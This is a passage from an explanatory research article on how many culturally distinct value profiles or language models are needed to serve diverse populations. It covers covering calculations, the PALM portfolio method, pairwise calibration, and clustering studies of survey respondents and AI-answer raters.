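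A model with an imported preference for letting children argue back would have the opposite effect. After ten years only 45 percent would favour obedience, making the former minority the majority. A model that reproduced the group's spread of views would leave the shares unchanged, because equal numbers of people would move in each direction. Where models influence their users, this is a reason to reproduce the spread, and the comparison of misfit does not include it.

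The 2 percent figure is invented, and research on older media gives reason to be cautious about any such figure. Jackson and Medvedev's review of earlier research found no clear evidence that people who consume foreign media come to accept foreign values. Audiences often prefer national and regional programmes, and values diverged during the decades when Western films, television and websites spread around the world. However, they also cite an analysis in which more educated people across the world were culturally closer to Americans, though that correlation does not show that schooling changed their values.

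Chatbots may influence people differently from foreign television, because a chatbot answers a person's own question, often in that person's language, and can argue back. Researchers who have used media to change norms in non-Western communities took care to work with local organisations on productions made for the local culture. If familiarity makes a message more persuasive, a culturally adapted model could influence its users more than an unadapted one, including on points where the value profile it targets is wrong.

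A change in wording or opinion right after a conversation with a chatbot would show that a group's values had shifted only if it lasted and was common enough to move the group's average. The seventh round of the World Values Survey is a useful baseline because it was complete before most people had used a chatbot. In later rounds, researchers would have to compare chatbot users with similar people who rarely use chatbots, and even then the two groups may have differed in their values from the start.

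## How many profiles would cover a population to a given tolerance?

A developer can place value profiles wherever people's values lie, rather than starting from countries or regions, and let each person use the nearest one. This is a covering problem. The developer can either fix the tolerance and find the smallest number of profiles that brings everyone within it, or fix the number of profiles, K, and find how small the remaining misfit can get.

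If a single value, such as how strongly people feel that children should obey, follows a bell curve, one profile fits best at the average. The average squared misfit then equals the variance, which counts as 100 percent here. With two profiles, people above the average use one and people below it use the other. Each profile fits best at the average of its own users, 0.80 standard deviations from the overall average. This removes 0.80², or 64 percent, of the squared misfit and leaves 36 percent.

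For larger numbers of profiles, a computer can find the positions by repeatedly assigning everyone to the nearest profile and then moving each profile to the average of its users.

| Profiles | Best positions, in standard deviations from the average | Squared misfit left | People within half a standard deviation of a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 38% |
| 2 | ±0.80 | 36% | 57% |
| 4 | ±0.45, ±1.51 | 12% | 93% |
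| 8 | ±0.25, ±0.76, ±1.34, ±2.15 | 3.5% | 99% |

National profiles remove much less of the variation, only the between-country share, which was 7.4 percent in Desmet and colleagues' data. Two profiles can remove 64 percent because they divide people by the value itself rather than by where they live.

To get this reduction in misfit, though, the developer has to know which profile suits each user. If two countries of equal size have a between-country share of 7.4 percent, their averages lie 0.27 standard deviations on either side of the middle. Giving everyone in the stricter country the profile at +0.80 and everyone in the other the one at −0.80 would raise the average squared misfit to about 120 percent of what a single profile in the middle would produce.

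### Why the number of values matters

The more values people differ on, the harder it is to cover a population with profiles. With two values, people are points on a flat map. To halve the distance to the nearest profile, a developer needs twice as many profiles along each side of the map, or four times as many in all. With D values, the developer needs 2^D times as many. Halving the squared misfit only requires shrinking distances by a factor of √2, but that still takes 2^(D/2) times as many profiles.

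The misfit falls roughly as K^(−2/D) as the number of profiles, K, grows. If the D values are unrelated and follow bell curves of equal width, no placement of K profiles can leave a smaller share of the misfit than K^(−2/D).

| Unrelated values | Profiles needed to halve the squared misfit | To cut it to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 times as many | 2 times |
| 2 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10 | 32 times | 1,024 times |
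| 20 | 1,024 times | about a million times |

Small sets of profiles do somewhat worse than the limit. With two values, two profiles leave 68 percent of the misfit and three leave 46 percent. With ten values, two profiles leave 94 percent, because they can divide people along only one direction out of ten.

Real values are related to one another, which reduces the number of profiles needed. If two of ten values accounted for 80 percent of all the variation, four profiles, one for each combination of high and low on those two values, would leave about 49 percent of the total misfit. With ten equally important values, halving the misfit would take at least 32 profiles. If people fell into a few tight clusters, one profile per cluster would be enough, however many values there were.

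Ignoring the less important values limits how closely profiles can match people's answers, though. The two axes of the cultural map capture 39 percent of the variation in individual answers, so profiles that differ only along those axes leave at least 61 percent uncaptured, even if there are thousands of them. Some of that remainder is noise, which no profile could match.

### Good service on average, or nobody badly served?

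In the single-value example, two profiles at ±0.80 minimise the average squared misfit, but only 57 percent of people are within half a standard deviation of either profile. Moving the profiles to ±0.50 raises that share to 68 percent, but it also raises the average squared misfit from 36 to 45 percent. The best positions therefore depend on whether the developer wants to minimise average squared misfit or have the most people within a given distance of a profile.

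The most demanding aim is a portfolio, a set of models in which everyone has at least one within the tolerance. With a tolerance of half a standard deviation, four evenly spaced profiles reach 95 percent of people and six reach 99.7 percent. If the bell curve held for the whole world, the remaining 0.3 percent would be about 22 million people. Reaching nearly all of them would take seven more profiles, which would barely change the average.

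*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the same conflict with rewards instead of distances. Three equally common types of user want summaries of different lengths. Type A gives long summaries 4 points, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. Type B gives short ones 4, medium ones 1 and long ones 0. Type C gives medium ones 1 and the others 0. The table extends the example to several models, with each user choosing the one they like best. The shortfall is the difference between the score a user gives the summary they receive and the highest score they would give any summary.

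| Summaries on offer | A | B | C | Average score | Lowest score | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 3 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 | 4 |
| Long and medium | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 1 | 3 |
| Long and short | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2.67 | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3.00 | 1 | 0 |

With a single model, long or short summaries give the highest average score, but medium ones give the highest minimum score. With two models, long and short summaries give the highest average and the smallest maximum shortfall, but type C would still prefer long and medium. If type C made up 2 percent of users instead of one-third, adding the third model would raise the average by only 0.02 points, but it would still remove the largest shortfall.

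Shirali and colleagues argue that a developer who can offer only one model should train it on the average reward across user types. Comparisons show how much better a person finds one answer than another, but not how satisfied they are overall. If type C gave every summary ten more points, C's choices would stay the same, but C would no longer have the lowest score. The extra points would change neither the ranking by average reward nor the shortfall, so the shortfall is a safer measure of bad service than the raw score.

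Ordinary preference training doesn't maximise the average either. It would favour medium summaries in the example, because they beat each of the others, winning 50.3 percent of comparisons. A comparison records only which summary a person chose, so the strong feelings of types A and B count for little more than C's mild preference. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can recover the average reward from anonymous comparisons, but even knowing which pairs of comparisons came from the same person helps.

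More information about each person would also let developers pursue other aims. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, compare an answer worth 2 points to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but the first answer ranks higher under a rule that multiplies people's scores, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. A developer with only one comparison per person can't work out which answer ranks higher under such a rule, because responses split evenly both when everyone is indifferent and when two halves of the population fiercely disagree. According to the research they survey, two comparisons per person are enough under mild assumptions.

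### How PALM builds a portfolio

*Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) presents PALM (Portfolio of Aligned LLMs), an algorithm that limits the shortfall for every user. It starts from a fixed list of reward functions, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and describes each user by how much weight they give to each. If a model scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.4 on harmlessness, it is worth 0.75 to a user whose weights are 70 and 30 percent, and 0.50 to one whose weights are 20 and 80. Some versions subtract a penalty if the model drifts too far from its original version.

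There are infinitely many possible weightings, but neighbouring ones can share a model. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and a user's weights are 68 and 32 percent instead of 70 and 30. The change alters any model's score by at most 0.02, so the best model for 70/30 is at most 0.04 worse for this user than a model made for them. PALM uses this in three stages:

1. It lays out a grid of weightings. One reward gets a weight of 1, and the others get weights from a list such as 0, 0.2, 0.28, 0.39, 0.55, 0.77 and 1. The algorithm then rescales the weights to add up to 1. With two rewards, this list produces 13 weightings.
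2. It builds models only where it needs them, which Kim and colleagues call lazy search. For each weighting, it compares the best score of the existing models with a ceiling on what a dedicated model could score. It builds a new model where the gap exceeds the tolerance by most, updates the scores and ceilings, and repeats this until every gap is small enough.
3. It prunes the set by discarding models whose users the others already serve well enough.

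Each weight on the list is larger than the previous one by a roughly constant factor, because evenly spaced weights are too coarse for minor concerns. With steps of 10 percentage points, a user with weights of 95 and 5 percent might have to share a model with a user at 90 and 10 percent, which would double the weight of the first user's smaller concern.

The ceilings let the algorithm skip most of the work of building models. Suppose the best possible score is 0.8 for a user who cares only about helpfulness and 0.6 for one who cares only about brevity. No model can then score above 0.7 for someone who cares equally about both, because its score for that person is the average of its scores for the other two. If an existing model scores 0.69 for that person, a new one could gain at most 0.01, so the algorithm needn't build it.

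### What the size guarantee promises

Kim and colleagues prove that the finished portfolio never contains more than this number of models:

d × (2 + (6/μ) × ln(1/α))^(d−1)

Here d is the number of reward functions and ln is the natural logarithm. The parameter μ controls the spacing between weights on the grid, and α is the smallest weight above zero when the largest is 1. With μ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, the expression in brackets is 2 + 20 × 2.303, or about 48. The limit is 2 × 48, or about 96 models, for two rewards and 4 × 48³, or about 444,000, for four.

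Even these large portfolios come with almost no guarantee of quality. Under the theorem, a user's score can fall short of the best possible score by 2μ times that best score, plus 3dα times the largest total reward any model can earn, where d is the number of rewards. At μ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, the first term is 60 percent of the best possible score, and the second is 0.6 times the largest total reward when there are two rewards and 1.2 times when there are four. If scores are never negative, any single model meets this guarantee.

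A useful guarantee needs a much finer grid. To keep the loss within 10 percent of the best score plus 10 percent of the largest total reward, μ has to be 0.05, and α has to be 1/60 for two rewards or 1/120 for four. The upper limit on the number of models is then nearly 1,000 for two rewards and more than 760 million for four. As in the covering problem, the number of dimensions affects this limit far more than the tolerance does.

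### Why three to six models were enough in the tests

Kim and colleagues needed far fewer models in their experiments. They measured each portfolio's loss by comparing it with models made by the same method for particular weightings. The table shows the largest portfolio they reported for each task.

| Rewards | Weightings on the grid | Models built | Models kept | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
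| Brevity and helpfulness in maths answers | 13 | 6–13 | 3 | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Helpfulness and safety | 25 | 8 | 4 | 0.0% | 0.04% |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness and humour | 61 | 14 | 6 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Four qualities, including coherence and safety | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 | 1.1% | 6.8% |

Much of the difference arises because the formula counts the points on the grid as if each needed its own model. It must hold for any set of rewards and any collection of possible models, including cases where the best model changes at every step. In the tests, the same few models remained nearly the best over large parts of the grid.

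Changing the weights on a model's rewards often has little effect on its behavior. Kim and colleagues asked versions of a model with different weights on two rewards whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. With all the weight on one reward, the answer was that it depends on your perspective. With all the weight on the other, the answer was that it is not wrong. An even split produced almost the same answer as the second version, apart from some garbled text, while a 70/30 split produced the answer that killing animals for fun is generally wrong. A developer who spaces the weights evenly may therefore end up with two models that behave alike.

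Spacing made a large difference when the portfolio was small. With two models for the four qualities in the last row, PALM's largest loss was about 18 percent, compared with 49 percent for evenly spaced weights. The comparison somewhat favours PALM, which tried about a dozen models before keeping two, while the other method built only two. But PALM's search and pruning generally did worse on an evenly spaced grid than the full method did, so the choice of grid also contributed.

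Rewards can also overlap. The researchers chose the four qualities from a list of 19, with as little overlap as possible. They then tested the portfolios on users who cared about any mixture of all 19, and the losses grew only moderately. As in the example where two values accounted for most of the variation, the number of independent differences matters more than the number of qualities listed.

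Serving people well on average again took fewer models than serving everyone well. On the task with helpfulness and safety, a single model lost 17 percent on average and 44 percent in the worst case. Adding a second model cut the average loss to 0.2 percent, but the worst-case loss was still about 5 percent. The true worst-case losses are probably somewhat higher, because the researchers checked between 20 and 200 weightings per task and could have missed a worse one.

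The models, such as Qwen2.5-3B and versions of Llama with 7 billion parameters, were also small or old by 2026 standards. A more capable model might respond more precisely to changes in the weights, and a portfolio might then need more versions.

### Would the same numbers hold for cultures?

None of the four tests used cultural values. Most people want helpfulness, coherence and humour to some degree, and users mainly differ in how much they care about each. In cultural disagreements, people often want opposite things. For example, one parent wants the model to support obedience and another wants it to support arguing back. Since PALM's weights can't be negative, a developer would need a separate reward function for each side.

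Weighted rewards also describe moderate people poorly. Suppose one reward measures how far an answer supports obedience, from 0 to 1, and the other is 1 minus that score. A user who weights the two equally scores every answer at 0.5, so the fully strict model suits them as well as a balanced one. Two extreme models then cover every weighting perfectly. In the covering problem, by contrast, someone in the middle of the scale wants an answer from the middle, and two profiles at the ends would serve them badly. The developer could add a third reward for balanced answers, but she would have to know that people want them.

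If a developer used one reward for each of Schwartz's ten basic values, the formula's upper limit would be about 14 quadrillion models at μ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, far more than there are people. If each user cared about only two of the ten values, there would be 45 possible pairs, each needing at most 96 models, for a limit of about 4,300. Kim and colleagues prove a more general result for users who care about only a few rewards. The tests suggest that far fewer models would be needed than either limit, but they don't show that three to six would cover the world's cultures.

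### Matching how a population is split

A developer might instead aim for a set of models that, as a whole, disagrees in the same proportions as the population. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues call this *pairwise calibration* in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025). If 55 percent of people prefer an answer that supports obedience over one that supports arguing back, reward functions with 55 percent of the total weight should prefer it too. The same should hold for every other pair of answers. The calibration error, ε, is the average squared difference between the two shares.

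About 1/ε reward functions are enough, however large the population is and however many values its members disagree about. The proof works like an opinion poll:

1. Pick k people at random and give each one a reward function that ranks answers exactly as that person does. All k functions get equal weight.
2. Take any pair of answers, and let p be the share of the population that prefers the first. The share among the k functions differs from p only by sampling error, whose average square is p(1 − p)/k.
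3. This is largest when people split evenly, so it never exceeds 1/(4k).
4. Since the error averages at most 1/(4k) over all random draws, at least one set of k people must do that well or better.

For a typical error of 10 percentage points, ε is 0.1², or 0.01, and k is 1/(4 × 0.01), or 25 functions. Reducing the typical error to 5 points takes 100 functions. On questions where people mostly agree, 25 functions give a smaller typical error, such as 6 points when the population splits 90 to 10.

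A single reward function always ranks the same answer higher, so it can't closely match a population that is divided on a question. If people split 55 to 45, it is off by at least 45 points. Two equally weighted functions that rank the answers in opposite orders are off by only 5.

In practice, nobody has a complete record of 25 people's preferences. Feedback data usually contain a few votes on each pair of answers, often without showing which votes came from the same person. Finding a perfectly calibrated set from the population's shares is also computationally intractable in general, even for a single request. Halpern and colleagues therefore add reward functions one at a time, fit each to the error that remains, and then readjust all the weights.

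Halpern and colleagues tested this on four collections of comparisons between AI answers. Two to four reward functions were enough to beat the best possible single one, and the improvement tapered off at around six. This number is similar to PALM's, but it counts the functions needed to imitate the split in the votes, and in one collection the votes came from scoring models instead of people. Halpern and colleagues also prefer small sets because they worry that closely personalised models could create echo chambers.

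### A matched mix can still miss everyone

Suppose half of a population is religious and wants obedient children, and the other half is secular and wants children to argue back. A developer offers two equally weighted models. One gives religious answers but favours arguing back, and the other gives secular answers but favours obedience. The people and the models both split 50 to 50 on each question, so the models are perfectly calibrated on these questions. Yet every person disagrees with each model on one of the two questions.

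More data of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake. Halpern and colleagues point out that infinitely many mixtures of people can produce the same shares on every pair of answers, so a developer can't identify the groups from the shares alone. The developer would also need to know which choices came from the same person.

A random draw can also miss small groups entirely. If a developer draws 25 people at random, there is a 36 percent chance that none of them belongs to a group that makes up 4 percent of the population. Leaving the group out changes the shares by at most about 4 points on any question, well within a typical error of 10 points, so the set can meet its target without including any model that suits the group.

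A safeguard against extreme views could make this worse. Halpern and colleagues show how to remove reward functions that disagree with the population far more often than necessary, with a limited effect on calibration. But the method depends only on how often a function disagrees with other people. If 4 percent of the population disagreed with the rest on every question, a function that represented them perfectly would disagree with a randomly chosen person 96 percent of the time. The method could remove that function even if the group's views were harmless.

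How much this matters depends on how people use the models. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users answers from all the models, picking one at random for each request, or letting users choose the model that suits them. A realistic mix is a sensible aim for the first two uses. A user who chooses one model needs it to match their own combination of values, which is the covering problem again. With 20 unrelated values, 25 well-chosen people can reproduce the population's splits to within about 10 points, but any 25 profiles would leave at least 72 percent of the squared misfit between individual users and their nearest profile.

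## How many distinct value groups do the data show?

If a population falls into a few tight clusters, a short list of value profiles would be enough to serve it. Researchers have looked for such clusters in value surveys and in people's judgements of AI answers, and have found anywhere from one group to eight. Some of this variation reflects real differences between populations and topics, but much of it comes from how the researchers counted.

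### Groups in value surveys

A recent edition of the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map sorts countries into eight zones, such as Protestant Europe, Latin America and a Confucian zone. The mapmakers draw the zones around countries that share a religious or historical background, and an earlier edition had a separate zone for the Baltic states. Each point on the map is a national average, so the zones can't show whether people within a country fall into groups. Taras and colleagues found at most eight clusters on any dimension, but they also clustered averages rather than people, so their results have the same limitation.

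The sociologists Vladimir Magun, Maksim Rudnev and Peter Schmidt sorted individual Europeans instead, using the 21 portraits that measure Schwartz's values in the European Social Survey. Their method, *latent class analysis*, assumes that a population consists of hidden groups, called classes, each with its own probability of giving each answer. It also assumes that within a class, a person's answer to one question doesn't help predict their answer to another, so any correlation between questions comes from the mixing of classes.

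Suppose that in a survey, 44 percent of people want obedient children, 44 percent say religion is very important to them, and 28 percent hold both views. If the views were unrelated, only about 19 percent would hold both. The difference could arise if the population contained two classes, with the views unrelated within each. People in the first class, which makes up 40 percent of the population, have an 80 percent chance of holding each view, and people in the second have a 20 percent chance. The share holding both is then 0.4 × 0.8² + 0.6 × 0.2², or 28 percent. Someone who holds both views has a 0.256 / 0.28, or 91 percent, chance of belonging to the first class.

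Other pairs of classes would fit these two questions equally well, so a real analysis needs at least three questions and usually has many more. It goes like this:

1. Choose a number of classes, and guess their sizes and answer probabilities.
2. For each respondent, calculate the probability of belonging to each class.
3. Re-estimate the sizes and answer probabilities, counting each respondent towards every class in proportion to those probabilities. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures settle.
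4. Do the same for other numbers of classes, and choose between the results with a rule that weighs fit against complexity.

*Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe* (Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt, 2013), a working paper on 33 countries, found six value classes. The largest held 38 percent of Europeans, and every country had members of all six. The 2016 journal version, *Within-and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, used a revised model and a revised sample of 29 countries, and found five classes. Most of the five appear in most countries. The revised sample had 55,532 respondents, according to *Schwartz values in Europe* (Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt, 2014).

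One of the five classes, labelled "Growth", combines openness to change with concern for other people and for nature. Its share of a country's population is larger in Nordic and Western European countries and rises strongly with economic development. The other four differ mainly in whether people put social or personal goals first, and the researchers call them strong and weak social focus and strong and weak personal focus.

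Rudnev, Magun and Schmidt (2014), in *The Stability of the Value Typology of Europeans*, tested whether the five classes would reappear in the 2008, 2010 and 2012 survey rounds, with 155,467 respondents in all. The model also allowed for people who rate every portrait high or low. The general pattern held in all three rounds and each country's mix of classes changed little, although only some of the answer probabilities were the same. They conclude that the typology reflects "the natural structure of European societies".

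The test shows that the classes are not an accident of one sample, which has not been shown for most typologies. But it doesn't show that Europeans fall into five separate groups. If three large surveys each divided adults into short, medium and tall, they would produce the same three classes with the same shares, even though height is continuous. The labels "strong" and "weak" suggest that at least some of the five classes are also parts of a continuous scale.

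*Whose Values Support European Institutions?* describes each European as a blend of a few extreme types rather than sorting people into separate classes. It finds people close to every type in every European Union member state and concludes that the main divisions are within countries rather than between them. Both methods lead to this conclusion. A developer with five European profiles would need nearly all of them in nearly every country, in different proportions, so assigning one profile to each country would miss the variation within it.

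### Groups in judgements of AI answers and other texts

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to learn such structure from comparisons of AI answers. It treats answers as points in a space, where each user has an ideal point and prefers whichever answer is nearer to it. The ideal point is a weighted average of K prototypes that all users share, so one person might be 70 percent the first prototype and 30 percent the second. The developer sets K in advance.

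The number of prototypes, K, limits how many directions people can differ in, but it doesn't show whether they form distinct groups. With two prototypes, users can lie anywhere on the line between them, and with three, anywhere in a triangle. Chen and colleagues reported accuracy competitive with strong reward models of the time. They also warned that the available datasets were poorly suited to studying disagreement, because raters had followed rigid instructions that removed much of it.

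Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured how much of the variation in people's ratings a few groups can explain. A language model read some of a person's ratings and described the values behind them, such as "High tolerance for offensive language". A second model used the description to predict the person's other ratings. The researchers then searched 100 such descriptions for the two, four or eight that would serve everyone best if each person used the one that fitted them.

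A model predicts a new person's ratings better after seeing many of their earlier ratings. Each set of groups was scored by how much of this improvement remained when the model knew only the person's group. Two groups kept 60 percent of the improvement for ratings of toxic text and 51 percent for Americans' political opinions. Eight groups did roughly as well on both as a separate description for each person, which kept over 70 percent.

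Groups were much less useful for ratings of hate speech and for moral judgements, where they kept at least 20 percent, than for the other two datasets. The moral dataset is a weak test of how people cluster, because the researchers treated each of its 4,500 values, rights and duties as a rater instead of using human raters.

These groups predicted ratings better than demographic groups did. Two groups outperformed a division by country on toxicity, four outperformed a division by ideology on political opinions, and four outperformed a division by religiosity on hate speech. The comparison favours the written descriptions because they are based on a person's earlier ratings on the same task, and demographic labels are not. But it shows that a developer who has such ratings should use them rather than a demographic label. The political groups largely reproduced the liberal-conservative split,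 while the toxicity groups cut across every demographic category that Sorensen and colleagues checked.

Later clustering studies have found smaller gains, or none. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) took 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, divided them into two groups, and trained a reward model for each group. These models picked the preferred summary 53.2 and 52.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for one model trained on everybody and 50 percent for random guessing. The study used a small language model that was several years old, and part of the gain could arise because one group was easier to predict.

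The strongest evidence for a single group comes from *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* by Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026). They split each user's reward function into a shared part and a personal part, then tested whether the personal part helped to predict comparisons left out of training. They used two datasets built to preserve disagreement, PRISM, with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and Community Alignment, with 15,000 from five.

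On Community Alignment, the shared part raised accuracy from 64 to 67 percent. Adding the personal parts lowered it by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and even users with more than 250 comparisons did not benefit. LoRe, an existing method that also fits a set of weights for each user, got 99.5 percent of its training comparisons right but only 61 percent of new ones, so it had mostly memorised the data. LoRe's developers had published higher figures, but Eldagla and colleagues report, after corresponding with them, that a bug had affected those figures.

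The method might have missed real differences, so the researchers also tested it on data with known ones. In an artificial population whose members often wanted opposite things, each member's own reward function predicted 91 percent of choices, while a shared one predicted only 52 percent. When they added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent. The method can therefore detect strong differences with the amount of data available, though it may miss weak ones.

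One value profile may not be enough for everybody. The researchers kept only English conversations from Community Alignment and sampled 200 users, which probably removed much of the cultural variation. Most comparisons of AI answers also involve qualities that nearly everyone wants, such as clarity. If only one comparison in twenty involved obedience or religion, two groups with opposing views would be hard to detect from overall accuracy, even though their members would notice the difference when those subjects came up.

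### Why the counts disagree

People may form two groups on one set of questions and seven on another. *Who embraces AI in play?* (2026) sorted video game players into seven types by their attitudes to AI. Broad supporters made up 43 percent and consistent sceptics 11 percent, but others were more selective. One type, with 14 percent of players, welcomed AI that controls characters or adjusts the difficulty but rejected AI-generated stories and artwork, so a single question about whether AI belongs in games would not have identified them as a separate group.

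The count can also change as the same people reconsider. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), participants adjusted an AI system's personality on eight scales. The best number of classes differed between tasks and between participants' initial and final settings. Some counts group people by something other than values. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) found three groups among 115 users of a chatbot comparison website, based on their writing style.

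In other cases, practical limits determine the number of groups. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lets the company that supplies a robot fix the number in advance, because regulators may require the company to validate each version of the robot's behaviour separately.

When researchers use the data to choose the number of groups, the result depends on which selection rule they use. Two common rules are the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC). Both use the log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the observed answers are under a model. Adding a group can't lower the log-likelihood of the best-fitting model, so under either rule an extra group is justified only if the log-likelihood rises by more than a minimum amount.

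If 1,000 people answer ten yes/no questions, each additional class adds 11 parameters to the model: ten answer probabilities and one class size. Under AIC, an additional class is justified if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 11. BIC requires an increase of more than about 38, which is 11 times half the natural logarithm of the sample size.

| Change | Rise in log-likelihood (invented) | AIC | BIC |
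|---|---|---|---|
| From one class to two | 300 | Accept | Accept |
| From two to three | 60 | Accept | Accept |
| From three to four | 20 | Accept | Reject |
| From four to five | 4 | Reject | Reject |

From the same answers, AIC selects four classes and BIC selects three. If 10,000 people answered in exactly the same proportions, every rise in fit would be ten times as large, but BIC's threshold would increase only to 51. BIC would then select four classes and AIC would select five. A larger survey can therefore produce more groups even when the population is no more divided.

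Studies that sort people by distance often use a different rule, the *silhouette*. For each person, a is the average distance to the other members of their own cluster, and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The silhouette is b − a, divided by the larger of a and b. It is close to 1 if the person is well inside their cluster and close to 0 if they are on the border. Researchers choose the number of clusters that gives the highest average silhouette.

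In *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026), the number of clusters with the best silhouette did not suit the researchers' purpose. They grouped people who had judged whether texts were sexist. Among those who judged Spanish texts, two clusters had the best silhouette, 0.465, compared with about 0.355 for three. But one of the two clusters included both people who had called 7 percent of texts sexist and people who had called 89 percent sexist. The researchers chose three clusters instead, which reduced the typical gap between a person's rate and their cluster's average from 10 percentage points to 6. Both choices are defensible, since two clusters are more cleanly separated and three fit people's rates more closely.

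The silhouette also can't show that the data form a single group, because it compares a person's own cluster with another one. Choosing the number of clusters by silhouette therefore always gives at least two. If people were spread perfectly evenly along a scale from 0 to 1, there would be no distinct groups. Yet cutting the scale in half would give a respectable average silhouette of 0.63, and cutting it into thirds would give 0.59, so the rule would select two clusters.

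A smooth continuum can be divided into any number of clusters, and those clusters will still be useful. In the covering calculations, two profiles on a bell curve removed most of the squared misfit. The toxicity ratings are consistent with such a continuum, since using two groups kept most of the improvement in predictions and using eight worked about as well as using individual descriptions. The two groups could be the tolerant and sensitive halves of one scale. The English-language ratings in the sexism study are also consistent with a continuum. Raters in the three clusters labeled 22, 44 and 64 percent of texts sexist, and the middle cluster was by far the largest.

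If people fell into distinct value groups, few would score in between. Two equal groups with bell-shaped scores produce two separate peaks only if their averages are more than two within-group standard deviations apart, which means that differences between the groups account for more than 50 percent of the variance. Differences between countries account for far less than that on single survey questions. The groups in a typology have to differ by that much on some combination of questions for a gap to be visible.

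Whether values form distinct groups or a continuum affects a developer's decision to add another profile. If a population has five tight groups, the fifth profile helps a lot and the sixth hardly at all. On a continuum, each added profile helps a little less than the one before, so the developer has to decide where to stop based on how much mismatch is acceptable and how much another profile would cost.

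### What anonymous choices can't reveal

Even where groups exist, the usual kind of preference data may hide them. Suppose 60 percent of votes favour one answer over another. Perhaps 60 percent of people always prefer it. Perhaps everyone is unsure and picks it six times in ten, or half of them pick it nine times in ten and the other half three times in ten. If each vote comes from an unknown person, these three populations produce identical data.

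Asking people to rank more answers at once helps distinguish value groups, but the number of answers they need to rank grows with the number of groups. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts a theorem by Zhao and colleagues about populations made up of k hidden groups, in which each group has its own score for every answer and tends to rank high-scoring answers first. If people rank 2k − 1 or fewer answers at a time, some different sets of groups would produce exactly the same rankings. Ruling this out takes rankings of at least four answers for two groups and at least 14 for seven groups.

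Their example with four answers shows why. In one population, half the people rank the answers A, B, C, D and the other half B, A, D, C. In a second population, half rank them A, B, D, C and half B, A, C, D. In both, everyone places A and B above C and D, half prefer A to B, and half prefer C to D. The populations differ only in whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. If each person ranks just three answers, nobody's ranking includes both pairs, so the data can't distinguish the two populations.

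This theorem implies that anonymous choices between two answers can't be relied on to separate even two groups, because some populations are indistinguishable from such choices. It doesn't rule out separating others. When Li and colleagues trained a small model on artificial data, pairwise choices were no better than random guessing at identifying who belonged together when there were three or four groups, but they were better than random when there were two. Longer rankings recovered the groups.

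Few people will rank 14 answers, so Li and colleagues add machine-written answers to each ranking and assume that people would put them last. In a check with a scoring model, over 81 percent of the added answers scored below the existing ones. The method grouped the data considerably better than earlier methods on two datasets. But no person judged the added answers, so any groups found this way depend partly on that assumption.

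A more direct remedy is to link several answers from the same person, which requires only a shared label, not a name. In the example, each person could compare A with B and then C with D. If those who choose A also choose C, the first population is the right one. Latent class analysis works on the European data because each respondent's ratings of all 21 portraits are linked.

Asking people the same question twice separates disagreement from indecision. Of the three populations that split 60 to 40, everyone in the first repeats their answer, compared with 52 percent in the second and 70 percent in the third. Real raters are not always consistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM in which someone rated the same answer to the same request twice and gave scores 15 to 90 points apart. The search only covered gaps of at least 15 points, so it doesn't show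 how common such inconsistencies are.

Indecision could also explain an apparent conflict between two results. Halpern and colleagues needed two to four reward functions to reproduce how votes split, while Eldagla and colleagues gained nothing from giving each user a separate one. If everyone chose one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, the population would have only one group, but matching its votes with fixed reward functions would require opposing ones.

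Placing a person in a group can take many more answers from that person than discovering that the group exists, because each answer may be only a weak clue. The same is true of guessing someone's country from a survey.

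## Does each value profile need a model of its own?

One model can follow several value profiles, so a developer who settles on five profiles may not need five models. Separately trained models can also end up with nearly the same profile. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 language models a choice between pieces of advice that suited different cultures. All 17 preferred the norms of Northern and Western Europe, and the median model picked Nordic-style advice about twice as often as chance. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) likewise found that models fit a few countries well and most countries poorly.

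The price of adding a profile depends on how the developer delivers it, and the methods differ by a factor of many thousands.

### Five ways to deliver a profile

The most expensive way to give a value profile its own model is to train one from scratch on text from the country or region. The developer then controls everything the model learns from, but needs an enormous amount of text, which many languages don't have.

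Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of local examples. Suppose the original training used a trillion word fragments, and fine-tuning uses 60,000 examples of 100 fragments each. Fine-tuning then takes about 170,000 times less computation. The result is still a complete second copy of the model, because every weight may have changed a little.

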